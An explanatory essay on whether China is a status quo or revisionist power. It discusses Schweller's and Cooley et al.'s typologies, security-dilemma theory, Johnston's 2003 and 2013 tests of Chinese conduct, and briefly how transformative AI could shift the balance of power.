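# Is China a status quo or a revisionist power? The debate, its evidence and the approach of transformative AI

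## What the two labels mean and why the answer matters

Scholars of international relations have long disputed whether China is a status quo or a revisionist power, and governments have argued over it too since the 1990s. A status quo power is a state broadly satisfied with the existing distribution of power and the main rules of international politics. A revisionist power wants to change that distribution, those rules or both, and is willing to accept losses to do so. China's economy and armed forces have grown enormously since then, so the answer affects what its neighbours and the United States should expect from Beijing and how they should treat it.

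### Satisfied and dissatisfied states

The labels come from theories about the rise and decline of leading states. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out the best known of them, power-transition theory, in 1958. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power*, summarise the logic these theories share. A dominant state uses its wealth and arms to set the rules, hand out status and supply goods such as security and open trade. Over time its lead shrinks. The rules survive if the states catching up are satisfied with them. Otherwise, the leader must accommodate those states or face growing challenges, which often end in a general war.

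In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) uses economic reasoning to explain when states try to change the international system. A state tries when its relative power grows or when change becomes easier, and it continues until the disadvantages of further change equal the benefits. Good behaviour from a weak state is therefore poor evidence that it is content, since it may lack the power to do anything else.

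Neither theory measures how dissatisfied a state is. Schweller (1994) proposed a measure in *Bandwagoning for Profit*. Let x be how much a state would sacrifice to gain what it lacks, and y how much it would sacrifice to defend what it has, where both range from 0 to a maximum of n. The difference, x − y, places each state on a scale from −n to n. States below zero are status quo powers and states above zero are revisionist.

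Schweller names each section of the line after an animal. Lions are states that will sacrifice a lot to defend what they have but little to add to it. Lambs will sacrifice little for either. Jackals will defend what they have but sacrifice even more to extend it, usually by following a stronger state and taking a share of its gains, as Mussolini's Italy did with Germany. Wolves want so much more than they have that they will risk their survival to get it, and Hitler's Germany is the standard example.

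Subtracting y from x hides how hard a state would fight. If the maximum for each is 10, a state with x = 1 and y = 2 scores −1, and so does a state with x = 8 and y = 9. The second state would fight hard to keep what it has and almost as hard to get more, so few neighbours would regard the two as equally harmless. Schweller's definitions also tie revisionism to force. A status quo state may try to extend its values as long as it does not use military means, so a government that set out to rewrite trade law through diplomacy would still qualify as one.

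Cooley and colleagues have a different objection, that the line shows how dissatisfied a state is but not what it is dissatisfied with. They give the example of a state that wants a larger share of military power in order to defend existing borders and institutions. A single position on the line can't show that the state wants to change the distribution of power but keep the borders and institutions.

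Cooley and colleagues therefore distinguish dissatisfaction with the distribution of military power from dissatisfaction with the international order, meaning the settled rules and institutions that guide relations between states. These may differ from one field to another, so a government can like the trade rules and detest the human rights ones. Alastair Iain Johnston drew much the same distinction in his 2003 test of China's conduct. Combining the two dimensions produces four types of state. Cooley and colleagues illustrate the status quo and reformist types with recent examples from the dispute over the Iraq war. Clarke's (2020) reading of China's history in *Sino-US Competition and the Importance of Disaggregating China's Revisionism*, written for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, provides examples of the other two.

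| Type | International order | Distribution of military power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Satisfied | Satisfied | US allies that opposed the Iraq war in 2002–03 |
| Reformist | Wants change | Satisfied | United States under George W. Bush |
| Positionalist | Satisfied | Wants change | China under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao |
| Revolutionary | Wants change | Wants change | China in the mid-1960s |

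These four categories are ideal types, and real states fall somewhere between them. A "reformist" state may want very deep changes to the rules, so the label is not a compliment.

In the 1960s Mao Zedong's government gave material support to "wars of national liberation" across the developing world and opposed both superpowers at once. Clarke describes Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, as a reformist who accepted for the time being a world dominated by two superpowers. Jiang and Hu, who led the party from 1989 to 2012, benefited greatly from the existing rules, including membership of the World Trade Organization, and spent part of the new wealth on the armed forces.

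The phrase "for the time being" weakens that classification, because a leader who tolerates the distribution of power only because he cannot change it has not endorsed it. Cooley and colleagues make the more general point that a state has good reason to wait before it challenges anything if it expects the balance of power to shift in its favor. From outside, such a state looks the same as a contented one. China has had good reason to expect such a shift for most of the past forty years.

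Under this scheme, the leading power can also be revisionist. Most theories in the field treat the United States as the status quo power almost by assumption. Van Jackson argues on the blog Duck of Minerva that it has been both a status quo and a revisionist power since the 1970s, sometimes at the same time, and that American policy becomes more dangerous when Washington denies this. Calling every dominant state revisionist would make the word meaningless. But the possibility of American revisionism matters for judging China, because when Washington attacks a rule and Beijing defends it, treating opposition to America as revisionism gives the wrong answer.

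### What a state does and why it does it

The four types classify states by what they want to change, not why. A security-seeking state wants to keep what it has and expands only if it thinks its safety requires it. A greedy state wants territory, rank or influence for its own sake, even when it is already safe. Either may be revisionist. One government may want more of the world's military power because it fears a rival's share, and another because it wants to take a province, but their shipbuilding and budgets may look the same.

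Fear can lead a state to expand far beyond its borders. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, attributes Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly to its wish for secure wartime supplies. He also quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that the gateways of India, which Britain supposedly had to guard, were "getting further and further away from India".

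The security dilemma underlies such cases: one state's measures to protect itself make others less safe and look like preparation for attack. For example, an island that lives on imported food might build warships to guard its shipping. The same ships can raid a neighbour's coast and cut its trade, so the neighbour builds ships as well. Because the islanders know they meant no harm, they conclude that only an aggressor could have objected to their fleet, and they build more. The two states end up less safe, even though each was trying to protect itself.

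Jervis took the problem from the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. He concluded that the British were right that Germany had aimed its new navy at them, but that they overlooked how their own fleet already threatened German trade and colonies, whether they intended it or not.

In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) finds a similar pattern in President Obama's decision to shift American forces towards East Asia. Washington was responding to China's growing conventional strength, but Beijing thought the forces already in the region were ample for their stated purpose, and so saw the addition as hostile.

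Now suppose the neighbour's government wants to find out what the islanders are after. It needs diagnostic evidence, which is evidence clearly more likely under one answer than under the other. Landing craft would be more diagnostic than warships, because an island that intends to take the neighbour's coast must have them, while one worried about its food supply has little use for them. Counting warships would not help much, because a frightened island and a greedy one would both build them.

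The term comes from intelligence work. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA, Heuer (1999) gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he warns that analysts tend to collect facts that fit the explanation they favour, though most of those facts fit the rival explanations equally well. He concludes that one solid fact that contradicts an explanation is worth more than a long list of facts that agree with it. Much writing on China's intentions, both hawkish and dovish, consists of listing facts that agree with the writer's explanation.

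A government can also produce diagnostic evidence on purpose by sending a costly signal, an act that requires a state with one set of aims to give up much more than a state with the other. Islanders who want safe shipping give up little by signing a treaty that bans landing craft and lets inspectors into their harbours, but islanders who want the neighbour's land give up a great deal. A speech about peaceful intentions is equally easy to give in both cases, so the neighbour learns almost nothing from it.

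Signals that reveal a state's motives are harder to send. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can prove its good intentions without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither offence nor defence has the advantage. Where defence has the advantage, he argues, states of every kind buy defensive arms, so buying them reveals little, and a peaceful state has to make large concessions to reveal its motives.

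Disagreement over what China already "has" further complicates the choice of label. Beijing says it will not compromise on its "core interests", chiefly party rule, sovereignty, territorial integrity and development. It counts Taiwan, which has governed itself since 1949, as part of its territory. Glaser reports that Chinese officials therefore regard even forcible unification as a matter of security. Anyone who considers Taiwan's self-rule the status quo will call forcible unification conquest.

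Glaser thinks Taiwan is, strictly speaking, a dispute over the political status quo, and that security-dilemma fears make it worse. *Scared Strait* (Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher, 2024) rejects the description of the Taiwan Strait as a security dilemma. Facts about missiles will not resolve that disagreement, because the two sides start from different ideas of what the status quo is.

### What each answer implies for policy

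A state's motives matter because greedy and insecure states call for conflicting policies. Glaser writes that the standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, which means the United States should strengthen its military advantages, make its resolve clear and pursue policies that weaken the adversary. If the state is insecure, he recommends leaning towards defensive strategies, unilateral restraint and negotiated limits on forces.

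Reassurance and pressure each do harm when a government uses them on the wrong kind of state. Reassurance works on a fearful state because it armed out of fear, but the same restraint leads a greedy state to expect less resistance to its next demand. Pressure can persuade a greedy state that it will lose more than it gains by expanding, but a fearful state takes pressure as proof that its fear was justified and arms faster.

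Jervis takes an example of each mistake from Europe between the wars. British leaders assumed that Hitler wanted only to redress limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. They adopted a policy that would have suited a satisfied power, which Germany was not. France in the 1920s had kept a larger army and moved quickly against German assertiveness, and Jervis thinks this caution may have increased the hostility France feared.

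During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each began putting several nuclear warheads on a single missile to make themselves safer. Glaser judges that both would have been more secure if neither had done so.

Glaser thinks China, like Russia, is probably a mixed state, both greedy and insecure. Such a state is harder to handle than one that is only greedy or only insecure, because restraint alone tempts it, while a stronger deterrent makes it more insecure and may make it harder to deter.

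The usual solution is to buy weapons that can defend but not attack. Glaser argues that this fails over Taiwan, because China fears that a well-defended island would be more willing to declare independence. He concludes that Washington has only bad options there. The mixed diagnosis is more plausible than either pure one, but the original question still matters, because how far to lean towards deterrence or reassurance depends on how much of China's conduct comes from fear. That proportion may differ between Taiwan, the nuclear arsenal and the trade rules.

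Wrongly treating a state as revisionist may also help to make it revisionist. Cooley and colleagues describe a path that Steven Ward traced in earlier work. A rising state at first wants only higher standing, but after the dominant powers repeatedly rebuff it, it decides that it can get what it wants only by overturning the order. Clarke fears something similar for China. In July 2020 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said in a speech that Xi Jinping wanted global hegemony, and Clarke objected that such talk would push Beijing towards the behaviour Pompeo condemned.

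### Why AI raises the stakes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Transformative AI is a wider term for AI powerful enough to change economies and the balance of power between states on a historic scale. Either would make it matter more whether China is motivated by fear or by greed.

Great new wealth could satisfy a government that wants safety and prosperity, because there would be more to share and more to lose by fighting. It would do much less for a government that wants rank, because rank is relative. Schweller writes that revisionist states "must gain relative to others". Growth also cannot create more of a specific territory, so it would not satisfy a government that wants Taiwan.

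Even the hopeful half of this argument is incomplete, because a richer China would not automatically have a ruling party that felt safe. China's rulers count their own hold on power as part of national security. Clarke cites the historian John Garver's point that they cannot leave the global economy that makes China rich, but know that it also brings in liberal ideas.

A lead in AI could also shift power quickly. Gilpin argued that states try to change the international system when their relative power rises or when changing it becomes easier, and a large enough lead might bring about both within a few years. If China gained the lead and had until then held back because it was weak, it would have less reason to keep doing so. If the United States gained the lead, China might take risks out of fear even if it wanted only security, and observers would struggle to tell whether its motive was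 fear or greed.

How much time governments have to judge China's intentions also matters. Jervis observes that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an adversary had made its intentions clear, because the sea gave it a margin for error. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself. While power shifts slowly, other governments can study China as Britain studied its adversaries and correct their mistakes. A sudden shift would put them in Austria's position, where they would have to act before they had clear evidence of China's intentions.

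## Johnston's 2003 test

By the early 2000s many commentators had called China a revisionist power, but few had said what evidence would show they were wrong. In *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tested the claim by comparing China's recent foreign policy with a set of indicators he had chosen. He found less revisionism than the sceptics had described. Scholars still argue with the article more than twenty years later.

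### The claim and the five questions

Condoleezza Rice, then foreign policy adviser to the presidential candidate George W. Bush, wrote in 2000 that China was not a status quo power and wanted to alter Asia's balance of power in its own favour. Her opponents in the Clinton administration were more hopeful but accepted part of her premise. Layne divides the American debate at the time into two camps. One wanted to contain China, which for some members meant using American influence to force political liberalisation on Beijing. The other wanted to enmesh China in the global economy and its institutions so that it would learn to behave "responsibly". Both camps assumed that China stood at least partly outside an "international community" of states with shared rules and resented American dominance.

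Johnston broke this claim into five questions about any state:

1. Does it take part in the main international institutions?
2. Once inside, does it follow their rules?
3. Does it try to change those rules in ways that defeat their purpose?
4. Does it prefer a radical redistribution of power?
5. Does it act to bring one about, by force if need be?

Each question is meant to identify a revisionist state that the previous one would miss. A government might join an organisation and then break its rules, or follow the rules only until it had enough votes to gut them. The questions about institutions concern the international order, and the two about redistribution concern the balance of power.

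### Joining institutions and keeping their rules

China's record of joining international institutions is the easiest to measure. In 1977, the year before Deng Xiaoping's reforms began, it belonged to only 21 intergovernmental organisations and had acceded to 45 international treaties, according to the journal Revista IDEES. It belonged to 37 organisations by 1989 and 52 by 1997. By the end of 2003 it had signed 273 multilateral treaties, more than four-fifths of them since 1979. Most countries joined more organisations in those decades, so Johnston compared China with other states. He found that by the 1990s it belonged to more organisations than expected for its level of development.

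How China joined regional institutions is more revealing than how often it joined them. *China Engages Asia* (Shambaugh 2005) describes China's approach to the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue led by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Until the mid-1990s, China suspected that the United States might use such bodies to contain it. It sent observers for a year or two, and they found that the United States did not control the forum and tended to ignore it. By 1999–2000, China was participating fully in a range of regional organisations. A Chinese foreign ministry official told Shambaugh that his colleagues had needed "to learn how to play the game".

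This change from suspicion to involvement is good evidence against the view that China stood outside the international community. It is much weaker evidence that China was content with American dominance, because a state that wanted to reduce American influence in Asia would also have liked a forum that Washington neglected.

A count of memberships also gives every organisation the same weight. A Brookings essay on China's approach to economic institutions points out that it stayed out of some organisations and agreements that matter a great deal to rich countries: the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, the Paris Club of official creditors and the Development Assistance Committee of aid donors. According to the essay, China stayed out because it did not want the responsibilities, and because this left it free to lend and buy on its own terms.

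Johnston assessed China's compliance with five norms: sovereignty, free trade, non-proliferation, national self-determination and human rights. China's record varies too much across them for an average to mean much.

China was more conservative on sovereignty than its critics. According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, Western governments tried to weaken this norm through the Responsibility to Protect, the doctrine that outsiders may step in when a state fails to protect its people from atrocities. China defended the older rule in the United Nations Charter, so it was defending the existing order when it opposed Washington on this norm.

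China's trade record also supported Johnston's argument in 2003. To enter the World Trade Organization in December 2001, China eased or abolished more than 7,000 tariffs, quotas and other barriers, according to a column on interest.co.nz. The United States and the European Union have broken the organisation's rules more often and more severely than China has, according to the evidence to the UK Parliament. But this comparison can only include conduct that the rules cover, and many complaints about China concern state support for companies, which the rules cover poorly.

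China's record on non-proliferation was mixed. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but it had also supplied missile technology to Pakistan. The test ban is the more interesting case because it could have put China at a disadvantage. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would have preserved an American advantage in knowledge of warhead design.

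Self-determination is hardly usable as a test. Governments have never agreed on when a people inside an existing state may leave it, and China can appeal to the norm of territorial integrity when it denies Tibetans that right. Human rights norms are clearer, and China did badly on them. It signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

*Contesting liberal internationalism* (Heritage, Lee and Mao, 2020) reports an interview study at the United Nations that found China had absorbed the norms about how states should treat one another and had broadly rejected those that give weight to human rights. Across this evidence, Beijing keeps the rules that protect governments and resists those that protect people from governments. A ruling party worried about its own survival would behave this way whether or not it also wanted to replace the United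 States.

To judge whether China tried to defeat the purpose of the institutions it had joined, we have to separate ordinary reform from sabotage. Sampson and Wang (2023) make this distinction in the title of their paper, *Status-quo enhancing versus status-quo challenging change in global economic governance*. The International Monetary Fund can still do its job if a member asks for more votes because its economy has grown, but not if a member demands the right to hide its debts from the Fund's economists.

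In the Asian forums, at least, China left the rules alone, but they already suited it, so it had little motive for sabotage. Shambaugh writes that ASEAN's preferred cooperative approach was compatible with the "new security concept" that Chinese officials had begun to promote in 1996. He considers that concept a repackaging of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence from the 1950s, which include respect for sovereignty and non-interference in other states' affairs.

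### The balance of power

Chinese leaders in the 1990s often said they wanted a multipolar world, meaning one with several great powers instead of a single one. By definition, the United States would no longer dominate such a world, so Johnston examined this language as the most direct evidence of a wish to redistribute power. President Jiang Zemin's calls for a new international order came with complaints about "hegemony", "power politics" and a "Cold War mentality", terms that Chatham House (2025) reads as expressing concern about American influence.

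In 1997 a group of Chinese diplomats and officers went further, touring Asia and calling for the abolition of all international alliances as relics of the Cold War. American power in the region rests on alliances with Japan, South Korea, Australia and others, which the proposal would have ended. Shambaugh is unsure whether the officials were announcing a policy or testing how strong the alliances were. Several Asian governments told Beijing privately, and sternly, that they did not intend to give up their ties with Washington. Within a year Beijing had toned down its language.

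The episode shows what some Chinese officials would have liked, but not how much they would have given up to get it. They gave up almost nothing by making the demand, and they dropped it when it met resistance. A government with only a mild preference would act this way, as would a determined one that knew it was too weak to insist.

Chinese leaders had a more serious argument in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but many in Beijing doubted that. Officials and scholars debated whether Deng was still right that "peace and development" was the trend of the times. Shambaugh reports that after several months the leadership reaffirmed Deng's view, while accepting that the United States was not declining as his thesis had implied. It decided to improve relations with Washington and to be more active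 in shaping its own region. China chose accommodation despite its anger, but its leaders had American strength in view, so we can't infer from their decision what they would have done against a weaker America.

Johnston looked at military spending as a means of redistributing power. China spent roughly 2 per cent of its national income on its armed forces in the early 2000s, a smaller share than the United States. That share does not suggest a country mobilising to overthrow a superpower. But when an economy grows by 10 per cent a year, a constant share doubles the military budget in a little over seven years. Neighbours therefore have to worry about total spending, even though the share is a fair measure of how much a government is sacrificing.

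Other observers at the time disagreed about the results. Goldstein (1997), in *Great Expectations*, judged that the increases in capability that mattered most for international security had so far been modest, but he expected China's growing power to make conflicts more frequent and more intense. The Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA, 2004) was more concerned. It credited Beijing with skilfully courting Southeast Asia, but pointed to its unbending line on Taiwan and its rapid modernisation of fighters, warships, missiles and tanks. Chinese ships were also measuring depths around Japan in the name of marine research, and some observers linked this to future submarine operations.

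An analysis published by the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, an American defence institute, found that reform, diplomacy and the end of the Cold War had made China militarily more secure than at any time in 150 years. If that is right, fear of invasion can't explain the military build-up, but Taiwan might. Shambaugh found that Chinese experts regarded their surroundings as generally benign, with Taiwan as the key exception. An arsenal meant to stop the island's formal independence would look much like the one JIIA described.

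### Johnston's conclusion

Johnston concluded that it was hard to describe China as a clearly revisionist state operating outside the international community. China had become more integrated and more cooperative in international institutions than ever before, and the evidence that it was actively trying to undermine American dominance was murky. Johnston's evidence points towards a status quo orientation in some cases but not all.

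Johnston further qualified his assessment over Taiwan, where Beijing reserved the right to use force and the two sides do not agree on what the status quo is. He also saw a risk that a security dilemma between China and the United States would make his evidence out of date. China could then become more revisionist without the 2003 assessment having been wrong.

Some Chinese scholars dislike even the favourable verdict that China is a status quo power. The Center for Strategic Translation presents the views of one of them, Wei, who directed a research centre at China Foreign Affairs University. Wei rejects both labels and objects that Westerners who call China a status quo power imagine a process "in which the West teaches and we learn". He has identified a real assumption in the debate Johnston entered, because asking whether a country has joined the international community presupposes that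 the community was there first and that the newcomer must adjust to it.

### Which indicators measure aims

Most of the indicators measure behavior. The table shows how well each could distinguish a satisfied state from a patient revisionist, which wants to overturn the international order but is waiting until it is stronger.

| Indicator | What it records | What a patient revisionist would do |
|---|---|---|
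| Participation | Conduct | Join, for the trade, information and votes |
| Compliance | Conduct | Comply, except where a rule would keep it weak for good |
| Attempts to defeat the rules' purpose | Conduct, plus a judgement about purpose | Wait until it had the votes or the market power |
| Preference for redistribution | Aims, inferred mostly from words | Play the preference down, or speak of it vaguely |
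| Acts to redistribute power | Conduct | Build up slowly and avoid war |

Only the preference for redistribution concerns aims directly, and the evidence for it consists largely of speeches, which a state can easily make whatever its aims. The other indicators are indirect evidence of aims, and such evidence can be weak. Suppose an observer thinks China is equally likely to be satisfied or patiently revisionist, and that a satisfied state would join the World Trade Organization with a probability of 90 per cent and a patient revisionist with a probability of 80 per cent. When China joins, the observer's confidence that it is satisfied should rise from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. Five independent observations of the same quality would raise it to about 64 per cent. But the observations of China are not independent, because a single decision to be patient would produce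 all five.

The word "radical" creates another difficulty. Termine and Natalizia's *China may be challenging the US-led international order* describes an "incremental" revisionism that pursues its goals by moderate means. Such a state might want only a somewhat larger share of power each decade. Analysts would find no radical aim each time they applied the test, but after forty years the distribution of power would have changed radically.

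The test was better suited to its original purpose, which was to answer sceptics who claimed that China shunned institutions and flouted their rules. Those claims were about conduct, so evidence about conduct can refute them. Readers go wrong when they treat the results as a finding about what China wants.

This weakness is common in the literature. *中國國際參與的西方文獻回顧*, 游's Chinese-language review of Western research on China's participation in international institutions, found that scholars had debated the subject at length without strong evidence for their claims about China's future intentions. It recommends long-running studies, backed by interviews, of how the ranking of China's foreign policy priorities has changed and whether its participation changed with it.

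### "Hide and bide"

Critics who see China as a patient revisionist cite Deng's advice to his colleagues to keep a low profile, given after the killings in Beijing in June 1989 and the fall of the communist governments of eastern Europe. His phrase, *taoguang yanghui*, is often translated as "hide your capabilities and bide your time". On their reading, the good behaviour that Johnston recorded was part of this strategy. Rush Doshi later made the phrase central to his argument that China has long planned to displace the United States.

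Analysts could expect China's policy to change without believing in a secret plan. Roy found elements of three strategies in China's security policy: balancing against American power, accommodating it and trying to supplant it. He thought the accommodating element would probably shrink if China kept growing. A study by the think tank RAND called China's approach "calculative" and examined how long that approach would naturally last. It described three possible outcomes after that, in which China became chaotic, cooperative or assertive.

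One answer is that Deng's phrase is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a frightened government would also keep a low profile. China's leaders in 1989 faced Western sanctions and, as Shambaugh describes, had begun to fear their own overthrow. Deng's words fit a party trying to survive at least as well as one planning to dominate, and the translation that has him "biding" his time suggests a plan to dominate more strongly than the Chinese does.

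Mao Zedong's China is better evidence that weakness alone does not produce restraint. It was far poorer than the China of 2003, yet it armed insurgencies in Southeast Asia, tried to mobilise overseas Chinese against their governments and quarrelled over borders with almost every neighbour. Deng and his successors had more power and used less of it for such purposes, so something other than power must have changed. Their aims may have changed. They may also have kept revisionist aims but concluded that Mao's methods didn't work, since those methods had brought China little but isolation.

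Choices that required a sacrifice could in principle separate the two explanations. Joining the World Trade Organization is weak evidence because, although it exposed Chinese farmers and state-owned firms to foreign competition, it also brought the markets and growth that a patient revisionist would need most. The nuclear test ban is better evidence, because a state that means to challenge a superpower later has a strong reason to keep improving its warheads. But China signed the ban without ratifying it, and one treaty is not enough to decide between the explanations.

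The hide-and-bide objection cannot be tested if it treats cooperation as proof that China is hiding its aims and confrontation as proof that it has stopped, because then no conduct could count for or against China. To be useful, the objection has to predict that China's behaviour will become more revisionist as its power grows, most of all where it had earlier held back. Schweller's later work suggests a second prediction. He argues that a rising challenger must delegitimise the leading power's authority and order before any military confrontation. If so, a patient revisionist's statements about the order should show signs of its aims well before it has the fleet to fight.

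Many observers thought the predicted change had arrived in 2010, but Johnston argued in 2013 that China's conduct had changed less than they claimed. Even if its conduct did change, its aims may not have. Womack holds that China's ambitions stayed relatively stable for about twenty years while its capabilities grew steadily. He attributes the tension since 2008 to the shock of the financial crisis, after which foreign anxiety about China and Chinese assertiveness reinforced each other. The critics also believe that China's power grew without changing its aims, but they disagree with Womack about what those aims were.

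Johnston's results therefore refute the claim that China was an outsider, but they barely change how plausible it is that China was waiting.

### The findings two decades later

Johnston's finding on participation still holds, and it looks stronger when measured by formal membership. Revista IDEES, drawing on the party newspaper *People's Daily*, reports that China had joined more than 130 intergovernmental organisations and 400 multilateral treaties by 2015. Some of the rise from 52 organisations in 1997 probably reflects a broader definition.

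But China now founds institutions as well as joining them, and Johnston's question about participation was not designed to measure that. *Is China Building a Rival International Order and How Would We Know?* (Stephen and Scherzinger, 2026) identifies 93 institutions that China helped found between 1990 and 2024. China has taken the lead in more of them over time and has stopped founding new ones with the United States. Most are still regional or link a few regions. Stephen and Scherzinger describe the strategy as building on the established order without breaking it, and they caution that founding a new institution does not by itself show hostile intent. The United States has meanwhile left or undermined many organisations, so a comparison of the two countries' participation would flatter China more today than it did in 2003.

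China's compliance is as selective as it was in 2003. Heritage and colleagues write that Beijing carried out United Nations sanctions that directly limited North Korea's nuclear programme, but resisted those that would have crippled the country's economy or put pressure on individual leaders. It also interpreted the ban on luxury goods in its own way, which weakened the sanctions without openly breaking them.

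That example counts against Johnston's finding that China had not tried to change the purposes of institutions. Heritage and colleagues now see China as a maker of norms as well as a follower, and they warn against labelling it either status quo or revisionist. Johnston moved toward this view in 2019, when he argued that there are several international orders and that China supports some more than others.

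His reading of China's attitude to American power has held up worst. Chatham House finds that Beijing's recent global initiatives continue the themes of the 1990s and have "a clear counter-US framing". Brookings (2022) assumes that China is building up its forces to improve its position in the balance of power in Asia, and perhaps beyond; in 2003 that aim was still in dispute. Few specialists would now call the evidence murky, though the build-up alone does not show whether China is motivated by fear or ambition.

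## The dispute over China's "new assertiveness" in 2010

In 2010 many commentators concluded that China had stopped hiding its strength. It had recovered quickly from the financial crisis of 2008 while Western economies faltered, and it was quarrelling in public with the United States, Japan and South Korea. That May, Michael Swaine wrote in China Leadership Monitor's *Perceptions of an Assertive China* (2010) that the image of a cautious China was giving way to that of a confident, "anti–status quo" power, and that many Western pundits said the Chinese were finally "revealing their true colors".

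The claim that China became more assertive in 2010 seemed to offer a test of the idea that it had only been waiting until it was strong enough to challenge the existing order. Friedberg argues in *Hegemony with Chinese Characteristics* that rising states typically feel driven to challenge territorial boundaries once they begin to assert themselves. The financial crisis appeared to shift power towards China within months, so if China was a patient revisionist, it should then have pushed harder.

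Even clear evidence that China had become more assertive would not have shown whether its ambitions had grown with its power or been there all along. Who moved first also mattered, because a security-seeking state may act more forcefully when rivals press their own claims.

### Johnston's seven cases

Few commentators said what they meant by "assertive". Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, defined it as diplomacy that explicitly threatens another state with clearly heavier penalties than before. China would meet this definition if it told Washington that the next arms sale to Taiwan would bring a much heavier penalty than the last. Repeating an old threat would not count, however angry the tone. Johnston then examined the seven events that commentators cited most often.

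| Event | What Johnston found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen climate summit, December 2009 | China refused emissions ceilings, timetables and strict monitoring, as it had since the early 1990s | No change |
| American arms sales to Taiwan, January 2010 | The protest resembled earlier ones, apart from a threat to punish the companies involved | Little change, one new threat |
| The Dalai Lama's meeting with President Obama, February 2010 | Beijing protested in slightly milder terms than in 2007 | Moderation |
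| The South China Sea as a "core interest", March 2010 | Chinese officials probably never said this, but China did act more forcefully at sea | False report, real hardening |
| American exercises in the Yellow Sea, July 2010 | A general objected before the foreign ministry had taken a position | Reaction, poorly coordinated |
| Trawler collision with Japan, September 2010 | Beijing escalated after Japan kept the captain in custody | Reaction |
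| North Korea's shelling of a South Korean island, November 2010 | Beijing urged restraint on all sides, as it had before | No change |

China's foreign ministry uses fixed phrases, which allowed Johnston to compare its protests over time. In 2007 it called a US president's meeting with the Dalai Lama "crude" interference in China's affairs, but in 2010 it used the milder word "serious". Johnston thinks Beijing was acknowledging that Obama had postponed the meeting until after a summit with President Hu Jintao. After the arms sales the ministry used "crude", as it usually had. Its threat of sanctions against the sellers was new, but Johnston found no evidence that China had carried it out.

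In the Yellow Sea case, the United States and South Korea were planning exercises to deter North Korea, and South Korean media reported that an American aircraft carrier would take part. The Chinese general Ma Xiaotian declared strong opposition on 1 July. On 6 July the foreign ministry only called for calm, but two days later it adopted Ma's harder wording. Johnston suspects that the diplomats did not want to look weaker than the army, which would make the episode poor evidence of a decision by the top leadership.

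The trawler dispute is harder to judge. On 7 September a Chinese captain rammed Japanese coast guard ships near the islands that Japan calls the Senkaku and China the Diaoyu. Japan began legal proceedings against him instead of sending him home. Over the next two weeks increasingly senior Chinese officials, and finally the premier, demanded his release. China also cancelled official exchanges and arrested four Japanese citizens.

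Newspapers also reported that China had stopped exporting rare earths, metals that Japanese industry needed, to Japan. Johnston accepts that a real embargo would have met his definition. He checked Japanese customs figures for six categories of rare earths at four ports, or 24 combinations of category and port. Imports rose in 46 per cent of these from August to September. They still rose in 17 per cent from September to October, when an embargo that began in late September would have had more effect. Johnston concluded that any embargo was "a very ragged one". His figures make a complete ban unlikely, but they are compatible with an informal slowdown.

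Johnston made one clear exception to his argument, for the disputed waters of the South China Sea. Chinese agencies patrolled there more often and took greater risks to protect Chinese fishing boats. He noted that other claimants had also acted in 2009, when the Philippines passed a law claiming a disputed shoal and Vietnam and Malaysia submitted seabed claims to the United Nations. He also warned against treating these disputes as a guide to Chinese foreign policy as a whole. He pointed out that Beijing had coerced Taiwan during the 2000s, yet few serious analysts had inferred from this how it would behave in international institutions.

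The exception, China's pressure on weaker neighbours over disputed waters, still deserves more weight than one case in seven. It bears much more directly on whether China is revisionist than the country's refusal to accept emissions limits, which is weak evidence because India took a similar position to protect its growth.

### Choosing a baseline

Whether conduct counts as new depends on which years it is compared with. Alan Wachman made this point as early as April 2011, when he told the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that careless talk of greater assertiveness exaggerated how new some Chinese positions were.

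Johnston's baseline went back to the 1990s, and the rudeness of Chinese diplomats at Copenhagen looks trivial compared with earlier episodes. In 1995–96 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. In 1999 it let students stone the American embassy after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001 it held the crew of an American surveillance plane for more than a week after the plane collided with a Chinese fighter.

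He also counted the *People's Daily* articles that mentioned "sovereignty" each month from 1990 to 2011. The number rose in 2009 and 2010 but stayed below the levels that followed the Taiwan crisis, the embassy bombing, the plane collision and the anti-Japanese protests of 2005. The count measures how much attention the party's newspaper gave to sovereignty, not what China did about it. Letters collected by ChinaMed (2026) similarly argue that later word counts overlook open clashes with neighbours.

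Using past crises as the baseline has a further weakness, because a government could become steadily tougher in its daily conduct without ever acting as harshly as it did in those crises. *The Assertive China Narrative* (Jerdén 2014) supports Johnston's conclusion but recognises that China might have become less assertive after 2001 and more assertive again in 2009. It therefore lists 17 assertive acts from 2001 to 2008. Among them, a Chinese submarine surfaced in Japanese waters in 2004, Chinese patrol vessels killed nine Vietnamese fishermen in 2005, and China tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007. The list shows that such acts were not unusual, but it can't show that their frequency stayed the same, since Jerdén made no equally broad list for 2009 and 2010.

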